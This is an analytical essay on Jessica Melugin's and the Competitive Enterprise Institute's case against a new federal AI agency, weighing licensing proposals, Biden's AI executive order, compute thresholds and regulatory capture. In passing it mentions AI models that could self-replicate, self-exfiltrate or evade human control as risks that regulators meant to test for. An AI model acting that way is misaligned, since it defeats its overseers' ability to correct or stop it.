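# Jessica Melugin's opposition to a new federal AI regulatory agency

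## The proposals of 2023 for a federal AI agency

Jessica Melugin is an American technology policy analyst who argues that the United States should govern artificial intelligence (AI) through markets and existing laws. She opposes creating a federal agency whose main task would be to write and enforce rules for AI. The idea gained ground in Congress in 2023, a few months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, with support from senators of both parties and the head of the company that made ChatGPT. Melugin responded from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market policy organization. She has written little about the agency question under her own name, and much of the related argument comes from CEI colleagues and outside allies, so a claim from CEI is not necessarily hers.

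Fred Smith Jr. founded the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) in 1984 to make what it calls the "uncompromising case for economic freedom." Melugin directed its Center for Technology and Innovation, which CEI says promotes "market discipline as superior to regulatory intervention." She came to AI from antitrust. Her college thesis dealt with the Microsoft trial, she has held an antitrust fellowship at the Innovators Network Foundation, and she published "Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America's AI Edge" in July 2025, according to the Civitas Institute's *Jessica Melugin* page. "Don't Confuse the Platform with the Train," an earlier study she wrote for CEI, examines whether the law should treat social media companies as common carriers, like railroads. Her CEI biography now says that she "was" the center's director, but gives no departure date or new post. It also lists among her work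 a statement from the day the House passed the KIDS Act, a child safety bill. *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026) dates that vote to June 29, 2026, so she presumably left after that. CEI's page for the center still named her as director in mid-November.

### What an agency adds to a statute

Congress can regulate an industry without creating an agency. It can pass a statute that prosecutors, state attorneys general or injured people enforce in court. The rule then stays the same until Congress passes another act.

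When Congress creates an agency, it delegates part of this work. Within the limits of its founding statute, the agency can write detailed rules that have the force of law, usually by publishing a draft, taking public comments and issuing a final version. It can later revise those rules without a vote in Congress. Congress can also empower it to license companies, demand their records, send inspectors and impose fines. If a statute requires AI developers to test their models adequately for dangerous abilities and there is no agency, a judge may have to decide what "adequately" meant, perhaps years after the release. An agency could publish the required tests in advance and replace them when they are no longer adequate for newer models.

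Much of the dispute over AI is also about how early the government should step in. Under licensing, a developer needs government permission to build or release certain AI systems, and the government can withdraw that permission. Under preclearance, the government must approve each product before release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs this way. A manufacturer submits its trial data and may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Under after-the-fact enforcement, a company can release a product without permission, and the government or an injured customer can act if the product breaks the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising this way.

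When an overcautious FDA withholds approval, a useful drug stays off the market, and the patients it would have helped may never learn of it. After-the-fact enforcement lets both useful and harmful products through at once, and a court can only compensate people for harm that has already happened. People who expect AI to cause ordinary, reparable harms tend to prefer the courts, while those who fear a disaster that no court could repair want someone to check beforehand.

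However, an agency need not issue licenses. The FTC polices most of the economy without licensing the firms in it, and Congress could have an existing department license AI developers. An argument against licensing is therefore not necessarily an argument against a new agency. The proposals of 2023 differed on whether to combine licensing with a new agency.

### Altman's licensing agency

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. In his opening statement, he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for building and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, according to the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted a softer version, "licensing or registration requirements." Registration is much less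 restrictive because a developer only has to tell the government what it is making and can continue without waiting for a license.

Altman also said he would "form a new agency" to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* called licensing the centerpiece of his testimony. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that he also wanted safety regulations and tests that a model must pass before the public could use it, which brings the plan close to preclearance. According to SecurityWeek, he wanted the agency to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild," meaning they could copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers.

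GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train and deploy large models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. These companies make frontier models, as the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time are now called. A capability threshold spares small developers, but if a company needs a license to build a model as well as to release it, the agency has to estimate what the model will be able to do before it exists.

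In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described precautions that OpenAI already took voluntarily. It had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before release and had arranged for an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, to make a preliminary evaluation of whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. A licensing agency would have made such practices mandatory. Altman also wrote that OpenAI could not anticipate every beneficial use, abuse or failure of its technology and had to learn from how people used it. This admission was less helpful to his proposal, since a licensing office is unlikely to foresee what the developer cannot. Critics of an agency raised that objection later that year.

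The other two witnesses took positions on either side of his. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, asked for safety evaluations resembling clinical trials before wide release, and said the country probably needed "a Cabinet-level organization" for AI. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Like Melugin, she focused on what people do with AI, but she still wanted new obligations, including mandatory impact assessments for high-risk uses.

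Senators liked Altman's testimony. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs," according to Understanding AI. Congress never created the agency, and when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he had dropped his request for licensing. He now asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his first appearance. Supporters of an agency had lost their best-known industry witness. His reversal is weak evidence about the merits of an agency, however, because OpenAI had a commercial interest in the rules in both years. Opponents of licensing had suspected all along that the leading firms might welcome a permit their smaller rivals would struggle to get.

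### Three plans from the Senate

Two days after the 2023 hearing, Democratic senators Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, an updated version of a bill Bennet first introduced in 2022. It would have created a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission with power to write rules for online platforms, investigate them and penalize violations. A council that included technical experts would have drafted codes of conduct for the commission to consider. The commission could have placed heavier duties on platforms it designated as "systemically important." The 2023 version expanded the definition of a platform to include companies whose content comes mainly from algorithmic processes, which would have put services like ChatGPT under the commission's authority. The bill did not require AI developers to apply for a license before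 building a model. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, got no vote there, and expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further in July 2023 with the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Their commission, also of five members, would have policed technology companies alongside the FTC and the Justice Department on matters from competition and privacy to national security. The largest platforms would have needed a license to operate, which the commission could have revoked for repeated and egregious lawbreaking. Unlike the license Altman proposed, this one depended on a company's size and dominance, whether or not it made AI, so a small laboratory with a dangerous model could have fallen outside it. The bill died in the Judiciary Committee at the end of the same Congress.

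Only the third plan focused mainly on AI. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and the subcommittee's ranking member, published a short outline called the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. They proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to register information about its models, test them before deployment, manage risks and data, and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. Alongside licensing, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed after-the-fact enforcement by letting people sue AI companies for harm.

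The framework was a statement of principles, and no committee ever voted on it. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced models to go through a federal evaluation program before deployment. They placed the program inside the Department of Energy. By then even the Senate's leading advocates of licensing were willing to do without a new agency.

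Melugin disagrees with Hawley more about the remedy than the danger. In a later speech, he called for binding legal requirements on technology companies and described a chatbot that had coached a suicidal sixteen-year-old. In her radio reply, which Chicago's Morning Answer recounts in *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, Melugin accepted that his concerns were real.

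### The sponsors' case

Both Republicans and Democrats supported an agency in 2023. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham, Welch and the Democrats Richard Durbin of Illinois and Cory Booker of New Jersey among the senators who backed the idea at the May hearing. Their reasoning started from a low opinion of Congress.

Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, told the hearing that the Senate's purpose is to "slow things down," and he doubted that Congress could respond "quickly and with enough expertise" to the dangers the witnesses described. He noted that a week earlier the committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children through social media, a problem that by his account had gone unaddressed for almost two decades. If Congress takes that long over something on which everybody agrees, it will hardly keep up with a technology that changes every few months. An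 agency can hire engineers and keep them on one subject for years, while a senator's few staff must cover many subjects.

The case for an agency also rested on Congress's experience with social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to seize that moment" when the platforms were new, and that the results included predators and toxic content aimed at children. Durbin did not want to repeat what he saw as the mistake of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Congress had meant it to give a young industry room to grow. In a joint New York Times essay introducing their bill, Graham and Warren argued that piecemeal laws had failed, partly because industry lobbyists could defeat them one at a time, and that only a standing body with its own expertise and authority could keep up.

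The social media example supports a new agency less strongly than the senators wanted. Section 230 removed a remedy that the courts would otherwise have offered, and Congress could restore that remedy, or deny AI companies the same immunity, without creating a regulator. The example does show that a bad early choice can last a long time once an industry has grown up around it.

Marcus agreed that existing bodies such as the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission could respond in some ways. He described a model, close to what Melugin wants, in which the country would "stick to only existing law" and each agency would do its own thing. He objected that there are too many risks, and too much information to keep up with, for officials who have other work to do. He argued that somebody has to coordinate the agencies and that somebody should work on AI full-time. He conceded that even this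 would not fully solve the problem of a world that keeps changing.

Supporters could also appeal to history. The United States has separate regulators for medicines, aviation and securities, and Graham and Warren traced the practice back to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. The government checks an airliner's design before it enters service, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a reactor before a utility may start it. If the heads of AI companies are right about how badly their technology could go wrong, it seems odd to ask less of them than of an aircraft manufacturer.

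The comparison with existing agencies is the hardest part of the sponsors' case to dismiss, but the precedents support different things. Nuclear and drug regulators require approval in advance, while the FTC, which Graham and Warren also cited, is an expert body that mostly acts after the fact. Most of these agencies also oversee a fairly definite kind of product or business, whereas a single general-purpose model may draft contracts and suggest diagnoses, in fields that already have their own regulators. The comparison is strongest for the narrow agency that Altman described, with a few frontier developers to oversee and a short list of catastrophic dangers to test for, and much weaker for a commission with authority over AI in every field.

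## Late 2023: the argument that regulators cannot know enough

Melugin made her fullest signed argument against AI regulators in a November 2023 National Review article, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute reposted as *Biden Order on Artificial Intelligence Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators*. She was responding to the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, not to the Senate's plans for a new agency.

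The order, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave its tasks to existing departments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming, in which testers look for a system's flaws. Other departments had to study AI in their own fields or draft guidance for it.

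The order was stricter with companies that trained the largest models. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected their model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) from theft. The risks it addressed included models that could evade human control, find and attack weaknesses in software, or help amateurs make biological weapons. The order did not require these companies to ask permission. In comments published that day, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security said it was unclear whether the government could block the release of an unsafe model (CNAS 2023).

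### Melugin's reasoning

Melugin does not number her steps, but her main argument has four premises:

1. AI is a "dynamic technology," and regulators overestimate how accurately they can anticipate its course.
2. Knowledge of its uses and harms is scattered among the many people who build, sell and buy it.
3. Officials who write standards have to identify the risks in advance, without most of that knowledge.
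4. Their rules weaken the market signals that would otherwise lead companies to correct problems nobody had foreseen.

Melugin grants that some of the order's concerns may prove valid, but she concludes that its benefits don't justify the risk of harm from regulation. She argues that a rule aimed at a foreseen problem can make an industry worse at dealing with unforeseen ones. Suppose a regulator requires every legal chatbot to pass a test that checks for invented court cases. If customers then discover that the chatbots also miss filing deadlines, a company that has spent its budget on the test may be slower to fix that problem.

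Melugin adds that nobody can enjoy AI's benefits while removing all of its danger, and she quotes the economist Thomas Sowell: "There are no solutions. There are only trade-offs." She wants to keep what she calls "permissionless innovation," in which a company can launch a product without first asking the government. But Sowell's remark applies equally to leaving AI alone, which also exchanges some risks for others. It is a reason to compare a rule's benefits with its drawbacks, and that comparison could favor either adopting the rule or rejecting it.

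### Hayek and the price of tin

The economist Friedrich Hayek is the source of the idea, often called the knowledge problem, that no central authority can gather the knowledge that markets use. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts an economy depends on never exist in one place. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which house has just come up for sale. Such facts are hard to send to a planning board because statistics combine things that differ in location or quality.

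Prices get around the difficulty. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economize without needing to know what happened. Hayek wrote the essay against Oskar Lange, an economist who defended a form of central planning he called market socialism.

Hayek's reasoning supports Melugin's argument best where AI is an ordinary commercial product, because no official can know in advance what accountants or hospital schedulers will find a chatbot useful for. But Hayek was asking who should direct all of an economy's resources, and companies that have to report safety tests still decide what to sell, to whom and at what price. He also allowed that for scientific knowledge, "suitably chosen experts may be in the best position" to command what is known. He thought this was a small part of the problem, and added that somebody would still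 have to choose the experts.

Whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen is largely a scientific question, and a few companies hold most of the evidence. Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, observes that the only people who might know the answers to some questions about AI's dangers work inside the companies and are bound to secrecy. Such knowledge is hidden more than scattered. The price of a chatbot subscription does not reveal it, but a government can demand that the companies disclose it.

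Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, also supports Melugin's first premise. She writes that science cannot yet explain why these models work or predict which abilities they will develop as they grow. This is a serious problem for regulators, and also for the customers and investors whose judgment Melugin would rely on instead.

### How a number aged

The order's computing threshold is one way to test the argument, although the example is not Melugin's. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in about twelve days at full speed.

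The number of operations was a convenient proxy for capability because a developer can estimate it before training begins. When Biden signed the order, no model on the market had crossed the threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 article *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The first model to do so in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after President Donald Trump revoked the order.

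The threshold was meant for a handful of exceptional systems, but it has since become less selective. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It would then cover a large part of the industry. The projections for 2030 ranged from 61 models if investment stalled to 528 if it boomed.

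A threshold based on training compute can also miss capable models. Through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, a developer can get much of the same ability with far less computing. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and a count of training operations leaves that out. *Radical Optionality* (Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, a few months before R1 appeared, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

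This bears out Melugin's doubts about rules that officials write in advance. But Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly, while California, New York and Illinois have since written the 10^26 threshold into statutes. Winter and Bullock conclude that lawmakers should let a regulatory agency define frontier models, because it can revise the definition faster. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to assign the definition to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and to base it on dangerous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that a federal order of June 2026 already relies on tests of cyber capability. The threshold's failure is therefore a good argument against fixed numbers, but some people who accept that argument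 want a regulator with more discretion.

### Harms that prices do not carry

Markets correct many faults without any official noticing them. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the company has a reason to improve it, because the users harmed by the advice are also its paying customers and can switch to a rival.

If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have been its customers, so its price does not reflect what they stand to lose. Courts can make the developer pay for some of the harm, but no company can pay for damage greater than its assets, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Because such disasters are rare, a company could release several dangerous models without an accident and take its profits as proof of good judgment.

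Winter and Bullock, who are generally sympathetic to the market view, illustrate the point with the example of nuclear weapons. They say that critics of the rules for nuclear power plants may have been right, but that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without restriction. They think confidence that the market can handle AI usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will ever become that powerful.

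Melugin allows that "obvious national-security risks are one thing" but objects that the order goes far beyond them. The duty to report large training runs, which weighed most directly on AI developers, was mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so her argument is weakest against that part of the order. It applies better to the sections on labor, equity and consumer protection. Those sections were mostly voluntary, which Mark MacCarthy regrets in his contribution to Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* Melugin argues that the government's "enormous buying power" would shape the technology anyway. A company that wants federal contracts may have little choice about following federal guidance.

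### Learning before regulating

Supporters of the order saw its reporting and testing provisions as a way to give officials the knowledge they lacked. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying in reaction to the order that "you can't manage what you can't measure."

Hadfield develops this into a plan for a national registry, which she and two colleagues first proposed in July 2023. A developer would have to tell the government how much computing and data went into a model, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep the information confidential, and registration would not require a model to meet any safety standard. Hadfield's group suggested starting just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government's knowledge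 ended there, without claiming that danger began at that size. On this view, a threshold need not track risk very closely, and setting it too low only creates some unnecessary paperwork.

Winter and Bullock accept much of what Melugin says about prediction. They think governments have been "terrible" at foreseeing the course of technology, and cite a 1992 law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But they conclude that the government should hold off on detailed rules and start now on hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information, since that work takes years. Without this preparation, officials may have to regulate in a hurry after something goes wrong, when they know little and will probably be more heavy-handed.

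The Commerce Department's proposed version of the reporting rule would have placed little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. They add that none of those companies objected to the basic idea in their public comments, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would have to report and how often. The department abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked the order.

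This is a good reply to the claim that regulators cannot know enough, at least for frontier models, but it does not settle what they will do with the knowledge. Hadfield hopes the registry will be the "seed crystal" for whatever regulatory agencies the evidence shows are needed, which is roughly what an opponent of such agencies would fear. She also wants commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, so that the government could halt its use by suspending the registration, which comes close to licensing. Collecting the information also carries risks. John Villasenor, another Brookings contributor, warned that a government list of who held the most powerful models, and how they guarded them, would be a target list for foreign spies.

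### Developers beyond the reach of American law

Melugin compares AI regulation to gun control. Gun laws may influence law-abiding people, she writes, but they do less to stop those willing to get guns by other means. Rules for American AI companies would likewise leave foreign developers, including some with ties to unfriendly governments, free to continue. She doubts that the order's language about "advancing equity" would trouble China or Russia, and thinks it might discourage experiments at home.

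The order did reach some foreign developers, because it directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. Hadfield's registry would reach others, since a foreign company could not easily sell to American businesses that had to check its registration. She notes that China has its own registration rules for algorithms and chatbots, so its companies do not have quite the "unfettered innovation" that Melugin describes.

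Neither measure would do much about a foreign laboratory that trains a model on its own chips and has no American customers. Winter and Bullock concede part of Melugin's point. They doubt that restricting innovation in democracies would lower the long-term risk of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. This counts more against rules that impose a heavier burden. The United States is unlikely to lose its lead because of an occasional report to the Commerce Department, but it might if a license held up every new model for months.

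### Congress and the major questions doctrine

Melugin's last objection is that the president made a decision that belonged to Congress. She singles out a comment by Maia Hamin in the Atlantic Council's *Experts react*. Hamin noted that NIST would write standards for red-teaming and that a separate provision required companies to disclose their results. She thought the two together could lead to something like pre-release testing "without needing to wait on congressional action." Melugin replies that such a policy has problems, but that if the country is to adopt it, Congress should make that decision.

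An executive order can use only powers Congress has already granted. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to secure supplies for national defense. Villasenor called this a "problematic expansion" of the act. Neil Chilson (2024), an ally of Melugin's on this point, told a House oversight hearing that the order imposed new regulation without authority from Congress. He counted 136 tasks in it, including eleven proposed regulations.

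Melugin expected a challenge under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court uses to interpret statutes. The doctrine requires an agency that claims a power of extraordinary economic or political significance to show "clear congressional authorization" rather than rely on vague wording. Courts are especially wary when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which Melugin cites, the Court rejected a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from power plants because the plan rested on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act.

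She writes that the courts might find the AI order "unconstitutional," as with Biden's policies on vaccine mandates and student loans. The word is a little imprecise, because in those cases the Court held that the statutes did not give the administration the power it claimed, and Congress could still have granted it. The case against the AI order would have been mixed. It used a Cold War statute in a novel way, but requiring a handful of companies to send reports was a much smaller step than canceling some $430 billion in student debt.

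No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order, and the major questions doctrine now looks weaker than it did in 2023. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result by interpreting the statute in the ordinary way. Ronald Levin, a law professor, concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may matter less in future than people had assumed.

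Even in its strongest form, the doctrine would not block a federal AI agency that Congress created with clearly defined powers. The 2023 Senate bills would have provided the debate and vote that Melugin said Biden's order lacked.

### Old agencies and new ones

MacCarthy praised Biden's order for not creating an AI regulator. He argued that the benefits and risks of AI appear only in particular uses, which specialized agencies understand best. Melugin would agree with him about a new agency, but in her article she attacked the work the order gave to existing ones. If officials know too little about AI to set standards for it, that problem applies to the FDA and the Commerce Department as well as to any agency Congress might create.

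A sector regulator does have some advantages. FDA staff, for example, already know how a faulty medical device can hurt a patient, whether or not it contains AI. An agency that acts after a harm has occurred also needs less foresight, since it can examine the harm and a product that people have used. Melugin's argument about knowledge therefore counts against licensing and preclearance by any agency, old or new, but has much less force against a new agency that would collect information and punish harm after it happened. To show that the country should rely on existing law instead, she must also show that current agencies and courts can deal with the harms AI causes.

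## 2024 and 2025: existing law instead of a Department of AI

CEI set out its alternative to an agency in *Free to Prosper*, its policy agenda for the 119th Congress, which first met in January 2025. The short chapter on AI includes a paragraph headed "No Department of AI," in which CEI argues that a new agency would slow the technology through "bureaucratic meddling" and that Congress should rely on existing regulatory frameworks and keep their rules up to date. The chapter is unsigned and states CEI's position, though Melugin may have written some of it. It lists her and her colleague James Broughel as CEI's experts on the subject and recommends her article on Biden's order along with two pieces by Broughel.

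CEI also asks Congress to reject licensing and any other mandatory approval of AI models. It says such requirements burden startups, small companies and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, the most. It opposes an international AI regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency because it thinks such a body would undermine American sovereignty. It would leave most threats from "bad actors" to the national security agencies.

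The sponsors of any new rule would have to show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, identify alternative solutions, and rank these by cost-effectiveness and net benefit to society. For example, a senator who wanted to ban deceptive AI-generated campaign ads would need evidence that such ads mislead voters, and she would have to compare her ban with existing law. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission voted 5–1 to clarify that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers AI-generated content, according to the National Law Review. The senator might therefore need only a narrow amendment, or none.

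The test works less well for rare disasters. CEI wants proof of an "actual, measurable problem" but does not say whether only past harm counts. If only past harm counts, Congress could not act against AI-assisted epidemics until one had happened. The requirement is much easier to meet if a laboratory test showing that a model can help make a pathogen also counts. CEI does, however, dismiss fears of an "AI apocalypse" as highly speculative.

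### Price fixing by software

Melugin defended the use of existing law at a House antitrust subcommittee hearing on April 2, 2025, according to the official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence: Examining Trends in Innovation and Competition*. "Price fixing is still price fixing," she said, whether competitors do it in a smoky room or with an algorithm. She added that fraud is still illegal. She wanted to wait and see what problems arose, check which laws already covered them, and proceed case by case.

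The hearing's main example was RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices. The Justice Department sued, alleging that landlords had coordinated rents through the software and had also called one another directly. If the government can prove such an agreement, it is illegal even if a computer calculated the rents. The department could bring the case without an AI statute or an AI regulator.

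Alvaro Bedoya, a Democrat whom Trump had recently removed from the FTC, disagreed with Melugin about much else but also treated algorithmic collusion as a matter for antitrust law. But he noted that competitors increasingly just use the same software. Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another witness, mentioned the concern that algorithms could keep prices high without an agreement and so escape antitrust law. Existing law covers new ways of committing an old offense better than it covers conduct that has the same effect but lacks an element of the offense, such as an agreement.

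Existing law also depends on the agencies that enforce it. Bedoya said that an FTC case over insulin prices had stopped for at least 105 days because the administration considered him and another commissioner removed, and the two remaining commissioners had recused themselves.

Updating old rules has become harder as well. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, advises Congress to give any new AI agency express power to interpret its own statute. Existing agencies that apply older laws to AI often lack that clear authority. Congress could amend those laws to provide it, but that would mean relying on new legislation instead of existing law.

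### A model with dangerous cyber skills

Suppose a company plans to release a new general-purpose model next week, even though its own tests show that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. Three federal agencies have powers that might apply, but none of these powers is designed to stop the release. The FTC could act if the company lied about the model's safety. The FDA would have a role if the company sold the model as part of a medical device. The Justice Department could prosecute a customer who used it to break into a utility's network.

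The AI Now Institute calls the existing checks before release "haphazard." For example, a cloud service needs a federal security certification before it can hold government data, but a company that doesn't hold such data does not need one. In 2025 CAISI could test a model if the developer cooperated, but could not forbid its release. Export controls gave the Commerce Department some leverage over what foreigners could obtain, though Congress had not designed them to decide which models were safe for Americans.

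The national security agencies that CEI relies on can solve only part of the problem. They can pursue foreign hackers and warn utilities, but the developer in this example is a lawful American business, and the danger comes from what its customers might do. The government lacks the powers it would need to address that danger, but creating a new agency is only one way to provide them. Congress could authorize an existing department to hold back a dangerous model, and the federal model reviews of 2026 addressed part of the same problem without a new regulator.

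### The argument from regulatory capture

CEI and its allies also doubt that an agency would avoid regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, often by keeping out their rivals. The R Street Institute, another free-market organization, gives the most detailed account of how this could happen in AI.

It argues that officials understand advanced models less well than the developers do, so they ask the leading companies to help write the rules. Those companies have experienced lobbyists, and the founders of future startups are not there to object. The incumbents can then steer the rules toward practices they already follow, or toward definitions that shift the burden to other firms.

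Fixed compliance costs also take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. Suppose testing, lawyers and record-keeping cost $5 million a year regardless of a company's size. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. Volunteers who give their model away have no revenue to pay it from. Some small and open-source developers therefore leave the market or never enter it, and incumbents face less pressure to cut prices and improve their products.

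The economist Bruce Yandle calls the typical alliance behind regulation "bootleggers and Baptists." Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for the day. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applies the idea to Altman's licensing proposal. He says Altman's warnings may be sincere, but points out that OpenAI could gain by helping to set the standards for everyone else.

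Melugin has made only part of this argument, which R Street and Yandle make in full. At the 2025 hearing she said that Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had hurt "the little guy disproportionately." Companies with "a seat at the table" might cope with such rules, she said, but nobody knows what someone is developing in a garage. She added that a small innovator may lack the big firms' team of lawyers. These remarks concern the cost of compliance and its effect on new companies. CEI's agenda makes the same point about costs, as did Neil Chilson at the hearing. Melugin did not use the word "capture" or say that incumbents write the rules, and she appears to have signed no statement arguing that they would capture a federal AI agency.

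The companies' behavior only partly fits the theory. In October 2024 AI companies asked Congress to make the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, permanent. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) treated this as an industry trying to secure its own regulator. But the institute could not license anyone, so it had little power to shut out rivals. When Altman dropped his request for licensing in May 2025, the leaders of Microsoft and two other companies joined him in pressing senators for minimal regulation, as Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported. It is odd that they did not keep asking for a licensing agency if it would have protected them so well from competition.

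A possible explanation from R Street is that companies sometimes support regulation because they expect worse rules if they stay out of the process. By 2025, they had less reason to fear strict federal rules. On that view, capture is a danger when regulation already looks likely, and the companies' preference for no rules at all doesn't disprove the risk. The capture argument is still weaker against rules that apply only to frontier developers, because those rules would spare most small companies.

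### Capture without a new agency

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, accepts much of the case against licensing. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), he describes a license as inherently anti-competitive because it excludes everyone without one. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. By his account, broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually got these expectations weakened or removed, and the licenses ended up protecting the businesses that held them.

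Wheeler also doubts that licensing would work. The FCC has to hunt for pirate radio stations, one of which consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to be at least as hard to control because anyone can download and modify an open-source model.

Yet he wants a new federal agency that would bring together government, industry and civil society to set standards for the effects of AI, and enforce them against large and small developers alike. He compares this to the FCC's rules for electronic devices, under which even a talking Elmo doll had to avoid interfering with radio signals. His proposal includes a specialist regulator but no permit to enter the market, whereas CEI rejects both. It avoids the exclusion that a license creates, but not the fixed costs. If every developer must meet the standards, small ones may be worse off than under a license limited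 to the largest models.

Existing agencies are also open to capture, as Wheeler's account of the FCC shows, so sending AI cases to them would not remove that risk. The AI Now Institute finds similar weaknesses in the FDA. It cites a 2022 estimate that fees from companies seeking approval fund 65 percent of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports back on how it spends them. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, joined the board of the drugmaker Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. These examples show how a regulator can become dependent on an industry, though they don't prove that the FDA made any particular decision to please a company.

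Some of the remedies are fairly simple. Congress could fund a regulator from general taxation, require it to publish its meetings with companies and make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. But the AI Now Institute notes that restricting moves between government and industry can prevent an agency from hiring the best people, especially in fast-moving technical fields. Testing large AI models may also require cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products that the agency would oversee.

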